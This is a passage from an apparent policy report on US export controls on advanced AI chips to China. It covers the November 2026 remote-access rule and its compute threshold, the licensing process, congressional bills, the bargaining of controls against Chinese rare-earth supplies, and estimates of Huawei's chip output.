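Some people in the industry saw renting as safer. The operator can see how much a customer uses and can cut the customer off, which nobody can do with a smuggled server in Shenzhen. Renting also means that customers spend money on American chips instead of Huawei's. But a customer who is cut off keeps any model it has already trained, and an operator that earns most of its income from one Chinese customer has little reason to ask what that customer is doing.

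The exemption in the 2009 opinion always had limits. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud company could require a licence if the supplier knew a Chinese customer would use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, though few suppliers would know this.

### The 12 million limit

The control that took effect on November 19, 2026, is in a new § 744.24. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, if the supplier knows that they are for a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

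12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s

The limit falls just below the 758th chip. For Nvidia's newer Blackwell racks, which hold 72 chips each, the calculation at the B200's TPP is:

72 × 36,000 = 2,592,000 per rack

12,000,000 ÷ 2,592,000 = about 4.6 racks

A data centre can rent out four full racks without exceeding the limit. The limit applies to quantity, so a Chinese company can rent a few hundred Blackwell chips abroad even though it can't buy one there without a licence.

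A cluster of 757 chips is small by 2026 standards but still useful. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. The same work would take about five months on 757 chips. The limit would hold back a developer of the largest models much more than one training a model like those of 2024.

BIS adds together what a company provides from "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster described as sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data to work as one. Without this provision, a customer could split a training run between neighbouring buildings. But large cloud companies routinely connect their sites, so they may have to count Chinese customers across a region or even worldwide. Separate sites are much less useful for training a single model, but they work well for running finished models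 because each site can serve its own users.

The control also covers changes of use. If a data centre buys chips for Malaysian banks and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, it needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. The licence requirement applies to whoever has the chips at the time, even if they had no part in the original sale.

### One data centre in Malaysia

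If a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent orders 2,000 H200s for a data centre in Johor, the exporter needs a licence because Malaysia is one of the five countries added in November 2026. The headquarters test doesn't apply, because neither the owner nor its parent is based in a restricted country.

An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100. Next, the exporter has to ask who will use the chips. The company plans to rent some of them to an online retailer based in Hangzhou.

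| Arrangement with the Hangzhou retailer | TPP provided | Licence under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 600 chips in Johor | 9.5 million | No |
| 800 chips in Johor | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 600 in Johor and 200 at a linked site in Indonesia | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 600 in Johor and 200 at a separate, unlinked site | 9.5 million and 3.2 million | No |
| 800 in Johor, all for qualifying product recommendations | 12.7 million | No |

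If the retailer starts with 600 chips and later asks for 200 more, the Malaysian company must get a licence before providing them. Under BIS's wording, suppliers would then also need a licence to send other controlled chips to the Johor site, including those meant for Malaysian customers, because the requirement depends on which data centre the chips are going to.

American ownership would remove the Malaysian destination requirement, subject to monthly reports, but the remote-access control would still apply. BIS would presume denial if the Hangzhou retailer bought 800 chips for its own data centre in Johor, but would review the application case by case if the retailer rented the same 800 from the Malaysian company. Renting is therefore the easier way for a Chinese company to use American chips, even above the limit.

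### Existing customers and the recommender exception

Data centres that were already providing more than the limit before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so an operator's ability to keep its customers may depend on how quickly BIS decides. BIS also allowed 30 days for some shipments already on their way.

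Operators would be hard to prosecute for continuing a service that was lawful when it began. BIS can still put pressure on them by threatening future restrictions, because a data centre that loses access to new American chips will soon fall behind its competitors. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable", and BIS may have to defend them if it penalises an operator for past rentals.

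The exception for commercial recommender systems covers software that chooses products for shoppers or videos for social-media users. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. EconoTimes reported that operators must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions to use the exception. The exception could be very valuable to ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. But the same chips can train a language model when fewer people are online, and the operator can't easily tell the two uses apart without looking closely at the customer's work.

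### What compliance takes

BIS expects data centres, foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust" checks on customers, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. The export control also covers indirect access, so a data centre that sells capacity to a reseller needs to know who the reseller's customers are.

An operator near the limit has to keep a running total of the TPP available to all its Chinese-owned customers and check it whenever it signs a contract, links two sites or learns that a customer has a new parent company. This is manageable for a company with a few large clients but much harder for a cloud service that rents chips by the hour to thousands of accounts. Some operators will probably find it cheaper to turn Chinese customers away, even those far below the limit.

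Chinese officials called the controls "economic coercion", the Associated Press reported. Companies have raised more practical objections, and Morrison Foerster advised them to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. The control applies only when someone exports, reexports or transfers chips abroad, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting H200s that an American cloud company bought and runs in the United States. American courts would at least have jurisdiction over the operator in that case.

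The day after the rule took effect, President Trump said his administration was keeping data centres out of foreign countries because China would otherwise end up with all of them. According to EconoTimes, he promised "tremendous penalties" but gave no details and said he had not told his own officials. The rule does not ban foreign data centres. BIS will still license them, and the government is still offering to help finance some through its AI exports programme.

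## Who decides: agencies, companies and Congress

Under the formal process, a career official settles most disputes over export licences and only a few reach the President. Since 2025, President Trump has often made the main decisions on AI chips himself and left the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to write the rules afterwards. Companies therefore lobby the White House as much as BIS, and many members of Congress want to put parts of the policy into law so that neither the White House nor BIS can change them quickly.

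### How a licence dispute moves up

When a company applies to sell H200s to a Chinese internet company, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has nine days under its *Part 750* to check the application and refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite the law and the regulation that support it, and one that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the first of the committees below, which President Clinton's *Executive Order 12981* (1995) put in charge of such disputes.

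| Level | Chair | How it decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | A career Commerce official | The chair decides alone | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | An assistant secretary of commerce | Majority vote | 11 days |
| Export Administration Review Board | The Commerce Secretary | Majority vote | 11 days |
| President | – | The President decides | No limit |

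A department that loses has five days to appeal to the next level. Together these steps take exactly the 90 days that the regulations allow before an application must be resolved or sent to the President:

9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5 = 90

The time limit for reviewing an application is paused while BIS waits for the applicant to answer questions, checks the buyer or seeks assurances from a foreign government, so a difficult application can take much longer.

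Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, described how it works in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. The chair works for Commerce but is supposed to act like a neutral judge. When the Advisory Committee votes on the chair's decision, Commerce, Defense, Energy and State each have one vote, and a tie leaves the decision in place. If the chair approves the H200 sale and Commerce agrees, Defense needs the votes of both State and Energy to block it. Intelligence officials can attend but not vote.

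Kim wrote that about 1% of applications went to the Operating Committee and that departments appealed 5% to 10% of its decisions to the Advisory Committee, which therefore saw about 5 to 10 of every 10,000 applications. The figures are from 2021, when disputes over Huawei and SMIC were already adding to the committees' work.

Some members of Congress believed that Commerce routinely ignored Defense, so they tried that year to let a single department's view prevail. Kim replied that most of the chair's decisions followed unanimous recommendations. She knew the cases better than her critics, but she was also defending her own record. The low rate of appeals doesn't show who was right, because a department that expects to lose may not appeal.

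### Staff, money and delays

In fiscal year 2023, BIS processed about 38,000 export license applications in an average of 33 days. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications had stalled and that BIS had lost experienced staff and still had vacancies. One official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. The Commerce Department replied that BIS no longer rubber-stamped applications that raised serious security concerns. Closer review could explain delays for sensitive goods going to China, but Reuters found that exports to other countries had stalled too.

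BIS can't charge licence fees, so it depends on Congress to fund its staff. Congress raised the agency's budget for 2026, but the November 2026 rule will bring it more applications. A company can lose a sale if its licence is delayed, just as it can if the licence is refused.

### Two decisions from above

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026 that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. It cited three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said Kessler had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

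The Operating Committee's chair may overrule another department, but the dispute procedure gives Kessler, an under secretary, no role of his own. If he told the chair how to decide, he undermined the neutrality that Kim described. The other departments could still have appealed, but the reports don't establish whether they did.

The second case is the November 2026 rule on remote access. On releasing it, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's foreign-policy staff. Neither has a vote in licence disputes, and ECRA puts the Commerce Secretary in charge of the control list.

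Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, described the argument that preceded the rule, based on six high-level sources. Trump had approved action against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips in May and August, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler resisted. On November 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials took the matter to Trump in the Oval Office. Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China, the others disagreed, and Trump approved action a third time after calling Elon Musk. BIS released the rule ten days later. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest of the account.

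Trump also negotiated the revenue share on the H20 and announced the H200 decision himself. Although nobody publishes a count of his interventions, he has settled most of the biggest questions about chips for China since mid-2025. An elected President arguably should make choices this important, but the departments then have less chance to test a decision before he announces it, and whoever speaks to him last may change it. Companies also face a practical problem, because they must send questions and comments about the rule to BIS, which says other officials wrote it.

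### What the companies want

Nvidia argues that selling China less powerful chips keeps Chinese buyers dependent on American technology. Caputo and Curi reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick of this. Nvidia also has a lot of money at stake, and in May 2025 Huang told investors that controls had in effect closed a $50 billion market to American companies. The main reply is that China is building its own chips anyway, and that every Nvidia chip helps Chinese developers in the meantime.

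AMD makes a similar case but emphasizes the rest of the world more. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that other countries would adopt rival technology if they couldn't get American chips, and that wide use would help that technology improve. This argument is stronger against limits on sales to Malaysia or Brazil than against limits on sales to China, whose government promotes Chinese chips regardless of what the United States allows.

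American toolmakers mainly object to controls that foreign competitors don't face. Applied Materials told investors in October 2025 that the Affiliates Rule, which BIS later suspended, would cost it about $600 million in revenue over the following year. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the five largest toolmakers sold about $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024. It used those sales to argue for tighter controls and recommended closing the gaps between American and allied rules. Closing those gaps would address the American toolmakers' complaint, but they would still lose the sales.

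The cloud companies' position depends on whether a rule would restrict them or help them buy chips. Microsoft opposed limits on its own data centres abroad, but in late 2025 it supported a bill to put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon privately supported it too. Both companies buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that didn't exist.

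Anthropic has been the most prominent AI developer in favour of tighter controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting the millions of chips it would need to match the best American models. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from tighter controls, as Nvidia would from looser ones. When Anthropic warned about smuggling, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

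### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered five main bills to tighten the chip controls. Three of them may soon become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy.

| Bill | Main change | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American customers get advanced chips first | Passed the Senate in the 2026 defence bill, then dropped |
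| Remote Access Security Act | BIS can control remote use of chips | Passed the House, 369–22, in January 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No Blackwell-class chips for China for 18 months | Leaders agreed to include it in the 2027 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Tracking of exported AI chips | Same |
| MATCH Act | Tighter controls on allied chipmaking equipment | Same |

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to fill all outstanding American orders before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed the 2026 defence bill containing it by 77 to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The vote is weak evidence of support for the proposal, because it was in a package of uncontroversial amendments to a much larger bill. Mondaq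 reported that opponents doubted American buyers faced a shortage and feared the proposal would drive foreign partners to rivals. The White House also resisted it, and negotiators removed it from the bill in December 2025. BIS adopted a similar condition a month later in its H200 rule.

**AI OVERWATCH Act.** Senator Jim Banks presents his new bill as support for Trump's policy. It would extend for 18 months Trump's ban on exporting the most advanced chips to countries of concern, according to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Before weaker chips such as the H200 could be exported, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the exports would not reduce American supply, take foundry capacity or give unauthorised users remote access. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version by 42 to 2 in January 2026.

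Faisal reported that the bill would also give Congress 30 days to block a licence. But since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can block such a decision only by passing a law, which the President can veto. The bill would leave the H200 available for licensing.

The proposed **Chip Security Act** would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have given the department a year to impose such a requirement. Nvidia argued in 2025 that building a remote "kill switch" into chips would give hackers a way in, but a chip can report its location without one. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software. The bill would make that commitment legally binding and apply it to other chipmakers.

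The proposed MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to align their equipment controls with American ones, and would restrict sales and servicing by companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. Negotiators softened the servicing provision, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. The deadline gives American diplomats leverage, but allied governments could resent it and cooperate less on other controls.

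The **Remote Access Security Act** would amend ECRA so that BIS could require a licence for remote access to chips. The November 2026 rule controls only the supply of chips to data centres abroad. Faisal reported that the defence bill also contains language on remote access, backed by Senator Dave McCormick.

Companies that want looser controls have mostly tried to stop these bills or persuade the White House, and no bill to loosen the chip controls has made comparable progress. Banks told Huang at a Senate hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for keeping chip controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American industry.

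The bills have supporters in both parties. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backs all three measures in the 2027 package. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced versions of them with significant bipartisan support, according to *Tech* (2026), by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time on December 3. His was the last approval the negotiators needed, but both chambers still have to pass the final text.

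### Oversight

Congress can also influence licensing by making officials explain their decisions. An August 2025 law requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress each year on licence applications involving certain listed companies. In November 2026, Congress released information on the department's approvals of Nvidia and AMD sales to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). EconoTimes reported that the approvals covered more than 879,000 AI chips. Senators have voted to subpoena Lutnick if he skips a hearing on December 17. These methods usually take effect only after BIS has approved a sale, when the chips may already be in China.

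### Why Congress wants a statute

BIS can quickly reverse its own policy, as it did with the H20, but it can't waive a statute unless Congress allows it to. A statute can also give BIS powers it lacks, such as control over remote access, and require it to act by a deadline.

Administrations resist these laws partly because they want to be able to relax controls in return for concessions from Beijing. Lutnick's warning about a trade war reflects another concern, that a new restriction could provoke retaliation at a bad time. A performance limit written into law can also become outdated, as the supercomputer limits of the 1990s did, and Congress may take years to change it. The AI OVERWATCH Act reduces that risk by letting its ban expire after 18 months, though Chinese buyers could then wait for the ban to end.

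Supporters of the chip measures chose the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. To stop the measures, Trump would have to veto the whole bill. He vetoed an earlier defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him.

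## Trading controls in negotiations with China

Until 2025, American officials insisted that they would not relax export controls in return for Chinese concessions. They made three such trades that year, largely because China had begun to withhold materials that American factories could not easily get elsewhere.

### The older position

In August 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing, where Chinese officials asked her to reduce controls on technology with possible military uses. "We don't negotiate on matters of national security," she said, according to Fortune (2023). The two governments agreed only to exchange information about American export controls. Before the trip, senior Republicans in Congress had objected to letting China influence the controls in any way, including through working groups, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Hagerty (2023).

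This position rests on the view that Chinese trade concessions, such as buying more soybeans, do not make a chip that would help the Chinese military any less dangerous. Practice was not always so strict. President Trump intervened to rescue ZTE during trade talks with Beijing in 2018, although that case involved a penalty on one company rather than a control on a technology.

### What China can withhold

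Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets used in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines roughly 90% of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the magnets. On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025) noted that the Chinese announcement cited national security and non-proliferation, much as American rules do. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe.

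China's other main tools are:

- **Gallium and germanium.** Makers of radar, radio chips and infrared lenses use these metals, and China produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium. It has required export licences for both since 2023 and banned sales to the United States in December 2024.
- **Lists of companies.** Chinese exporters may not send goods with military uses to companies on the export control list. The separate unreliable entity list can bar a foreign company from trading with China or investing there.
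- **Investigations.** Chinese regulators opened antitrust cases against Nvidia in 2024 and Qualcomm in 2025.
- **Refusing to buy.** Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and kept most H200s off the mainland.

Rare earths changed the bargaining most because a shortage does damage quickly. A Chinese AI developer that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years, while a car factory without rare-earth magnets may stop within weeks. Bloomberg Law's *US Makes Export Controls Negotiable as Part of China Trade Talks* (2025) attributed the change in American policy to dependence on rare earths.

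When Beijing says it doesn't want American chips, Washington can't get much in return for allowing their sale. Refusing the chips also leaves China with less computing power, so the refusal is partly a bluff, but Chinese officials have kept it up even when Chinese companies wanted the chips.

These tools may weaken with use. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, to speed up domestic production. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so China keeps most of its leverage for now.

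### From Geneva to London

In April 2025 both governments raised tariffs to levels that would have stopped most trade between them. In Geneva that May, the United States agreed to cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, and China agreed to cut its new tariffs on American goods from 125% to 10%. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) said that China would "eliminate retaliation", which American officials took to include China's limits on rare earth exports. The published terms did not require the United States to relax any export control.

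The agreement broke down within weeks. American officials accused China of issuing rare-earth licences too slowly. China objected to the warning BIS issued about Huawei's Ascend chips the day after the agreement. In late May, Washington cut off China's access to most chip design software and restricted sales of jet engines and ethane, a gas used to make plastic.

Negotiators met again in London on June 9 and 10. They agreed that China would resume deliveries of rare earths and the United States would lift its May restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly linked the two, saying that once China delivered, "we'll take down our countermeasures" (Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu, 2025, *Lutnick says U.S.-China trade truce signed, 10 deals imminent*). The Commerce Department had already let energy companies load ethane and sail it to China, but required further permission to unload it.

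However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that month that the deal was not a "quid pro quo". The law firm HSF Kramer found the details on American export controls unclear even after the two sides reached their final agreement on June 24. Suppliers learned what the United States had agreed to when BIS withdrew the software letters on July 2, ending their restrictions.

### The H20 and the magnets

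In April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 "for the indefinite future". In June, Bessent cited that requirement to Congress as proof that the administration was not easing its controls. In July he called the requirement "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025).

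Lutnick said more bluntly in The Japan Times, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Rabello reported that a week later Lutnick described the exchange as an American offer to lift the H20 controls if China loosened its restrictions on magnets.

Bessent also justified the sales by saying that Huawei already had an equivalent chip. This is hard to reconcile with his other explanation, because if Huawei could replace the H20, China would have had little reason to trade magnets for permission to buy it. Huawei probably had a comparable chip but couldn't make enough of them. In that case, the H20 was valuable to Beijing, and selling it posed a greater security risk than Bessent implied.

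China bought hardly any H20s, so the United States gave up much less computing power than it had offered. This was only because of a Chinese decision that the United States did not control.

### The October controls and the November truce

On October 9, 2025, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China greatly expanded its controls on rare earths, adding five more metals and many foreign-made goods containing Chinese material. It also planned to review, case by case, exports of rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory with at least 256 layers. Those limits closely resembled the American definitions of advanced chips. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and controls on "critical software" from November 1.

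Neither side carried out its threats. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) set out what each side would do. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points and suspend measures against Chinese shipping. China's main promises on technology and materials were to:

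- suspend the October controls
- issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, for American users and their suppliers
- suspend or remove its listings of American companies
- end its investigations of American chip companies
- help resume exports from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, the Dutch chipmaker that the Affiliates Rule had brought under restrictions

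China also agreed to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028. Beijing had asked for the change to the Affiliates Rule. According to Bloomberg's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025), Chinese officials described the change as given in return for pausing the rare-earth controls. The White House put a BIS security rule in the same deal as soybeans and tariffs, though it did not use the word "exchange".

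China suspended its October controls but kept the licensing system it had introduced in April. The White House therefore overstated the effect of the general licences when it claimed that they amounted to removing every control China had imposed on these materials since 2023. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, China again promised to address American concerns about shortages, Kommersant reported.

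In December 2025, Trump approved sales of the H200, a much better chip than the H20. He said that Xi had "responded positively", but neither government announced a Chinese concession in return. If Trump meant the approval as part of a bargain, the public can't tell what the United States received.

### The extension to January 2027

The truce was due to end on November 10, 2026. In May, neither government would say whether the truce would continue, according to NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). At their eighth round of talks, held in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23, the two sides extended it to January 10, 2027. Xinhua's *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026) reported that they also agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each country and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.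 According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent said he was exploring "a bigger deal" and complained that China was behind on some of its farm purchases.

Each government then extended its own suspensions.

| Suspended measure | Previous end of suspension | New end of suspension |
|---|---|---|
| American Affiliates Rule | November 9, 2026 | January 10, 2027 |
| Chinese export ban on 16 American entities | About November 10, 2026 | About January 10, 2027 |
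| Chinese measures against 11 companies on the unreliable entity list | About November 10, 2026 | About January 10, 2027 |
| Chinese ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | November 27, 2026 | January 27, 2027 |

China issued two of the first three extensions and the United States issued the other, all on November 9. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) report that, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, China's two extensions carried out the agreement from the eighth round. The American rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), mentions neither China nor the talks, so an exporter reading only that rule could not tell why BIS chose January 10.

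### The remote-access rule and the Shenzhen meeting

BIS filed the extension of the suspension on November 5, reportedly the same day Trump approved the remote-access controls. It released the remote-access rule on November 16, three days before he was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

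The leaders met for about an hour on November 19, the day the rule took effect. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that they had agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) pointed out that China's account of the meeting did not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls. Chinese rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025.

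Five days after the meeting, China extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban (王, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). Despite its threat of countermeasures, China kept this concession in place after the remote-access controls took effect. It may be saving its response for the next negotiation. AsiaOne reported that the leaders were expected to discuss a further extension at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If they don't agree on one, the Affiliates Rule will return automatically, and the gallium suspension will end 17 days later.

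### The debate over trading controls

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, argued after the H20 decision that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable and had finally succeeded. He expected allies to wonder why they should restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment if Washington was willing to trade away its controls, Export Compliance Daily reported. The Dutch government, for example, has limited some of ASML's sales because it accepts that the machines pose a security risk. Dutch ministers would find it harder to defend the lost sales at home if the United States bargained over controls on similar risks.

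BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule after six weeks, so a supplier that had spent heavily on checking its customers' owners may reasonably wait to see whether the next new rule survives a summit before spending again. Bargaining also gives officials a reason to impose controls just to have something to give up, which makes their security justifications harder to believe. Miller & Chevalier observed that the government was increasingly using export controls as a foreign policy tool.

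On the other side of the debate, Bessent described the H20 decision as part of a "mosaic" in which each country had things the other wanted. National security involves more than chips, and the American military needs rare-earth magnets for its aircraft and missiles. ECRA allows controls for foreign policy reasons, and governments often lift sanctions in return for concessions. On this view, a control has served its purpose if the country can trade it for something worth more.

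The record so far gives some support to this second view. All three controls that the United States openly traded (the design-software letters, the H20 requirement and the Affiliates Rule) dated from 2025. Washington did not trade away the main limits on AI chips or the controls on chipmaking machines, and no ally is known to have dropped its equipment controls in response. The remote-access rule also showed that the United States could still add a major control during a truce.

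But the United States mostly regained only part of the rare earth trade it had before April 2025. That may have been worth what it gave up once factories were running short, but it was not much of a gain. Beijing also learned that cutting supplies brings concessions, and it has reason to keep supplies tight. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China would now fulfil its promises "step by step", according to AsiaOne.

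Some controls are much better suited to bargaining than others because they can be reimposed. If China slows its rare-earth deliveries, BIS can bring back the Affiliates Rule or cut off design software again, but it can't recover chips that are already in a Chinese data centre. Letting China buy chips in return for monthly deliveries of magnets therefore leaves the United States exposed if the deliveries stop. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States would never sell China its best chips, just as China would never sell its hypersonic missiles, Rabello reported. He called whether the H20 fell below that line "nuanced", and the administration has not said publicly which controls it would refuse to trade.

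## Measuring what the controls have done

Whether a control was worth keeping or trading away depends on what it achieved and what officials wanted from it. If Chinese companies stop buying from Nvidia, an official who wants to deny them computing power has succeeded, but one who wants them to depend on American technology has failed.

| Aim | Success would mean | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deny military uses | Chinese weapons programmes lack chips they would otherwise have | Scattered purchase records |
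| Keep as large a lead as possible | The gap in chips and computing power widens | Estimates of output, performance and installed chips |
| Slow frontier AI in China | Chinese developers release models later than they otherwise would | Test scores, release dates, developers' statements |
| Keep Chinese buyers dependent | They keep choosing American chips and software | Sales and market share |

The evidence on military uses is the thinnest. In January 2024 Reuters found more than 100 tenders in which Chinese state bodies, some of them military, had bought A100s after the United States restricted exports of the chip. Most of the purchases were small. A weapons laboratory may need only a few dozen chips, so controls that badly hurt a company needing 50,000 could leave the laboratory almost unaffected.

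### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei doesn't publish its output of Ascend AI chips, so outsiders estimate it from the supply of parts. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimated that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. The table shows where the memory for the 2026 chips comes from.

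| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower than high-bandwidth memory (HBM), probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from stockpiles and earlier smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI started from about 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before the December 2024 control, assumed that Huawei got 80% of them, and subtracted what Huawei had already used. To estimate smuggling, Epoch treated unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue as sales of smuggled memory. It called this method highly speculative, but the total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

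The estimate for 2025 is four times the 200,000 chips that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress as Huawei's maximum. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cited a similar projection of 805,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which attributed much of the output to dies Huawei had obtained from TSMC. Kessler may have been counting only what Chinese fabs could make. If so, he was right about Chinese manufacturing but greatly underestimated how many chips Huawei could ship.

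SMIC makes most of Huawei's new dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Nobody outside SMIC knows its yield, the share of dies that work. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported that SMIC's yield was well below TSMC's, and cited a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, compared with three for a similar chip at TSMC.

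Even so, a rough calculation suggests that SMIC can make enough processors. Each 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, and about 140 such dies fit on a wafer. If only one die in five worked, a wafer would give enough dies for 14 processors. Making the 1.07 million 950s in the table would then take about 6,400 wafers a month, roughly a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity.

Memory is much scarcer. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reported that Huawei had raised the 950DT's price by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000. The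 controls are not the only cause of the shortage, because HBM is scarce worldwide. Even Nvidia plans to reduce the memory in its flagship chip next year.

### How good the chips are

Researchers compare output in H100-equivalents, which they calculate by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses this measure but cautions against relying on raw speed alone, because it leaves out factors such as memory and software.

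On this measure, Epoch AI put Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 = 3.8%

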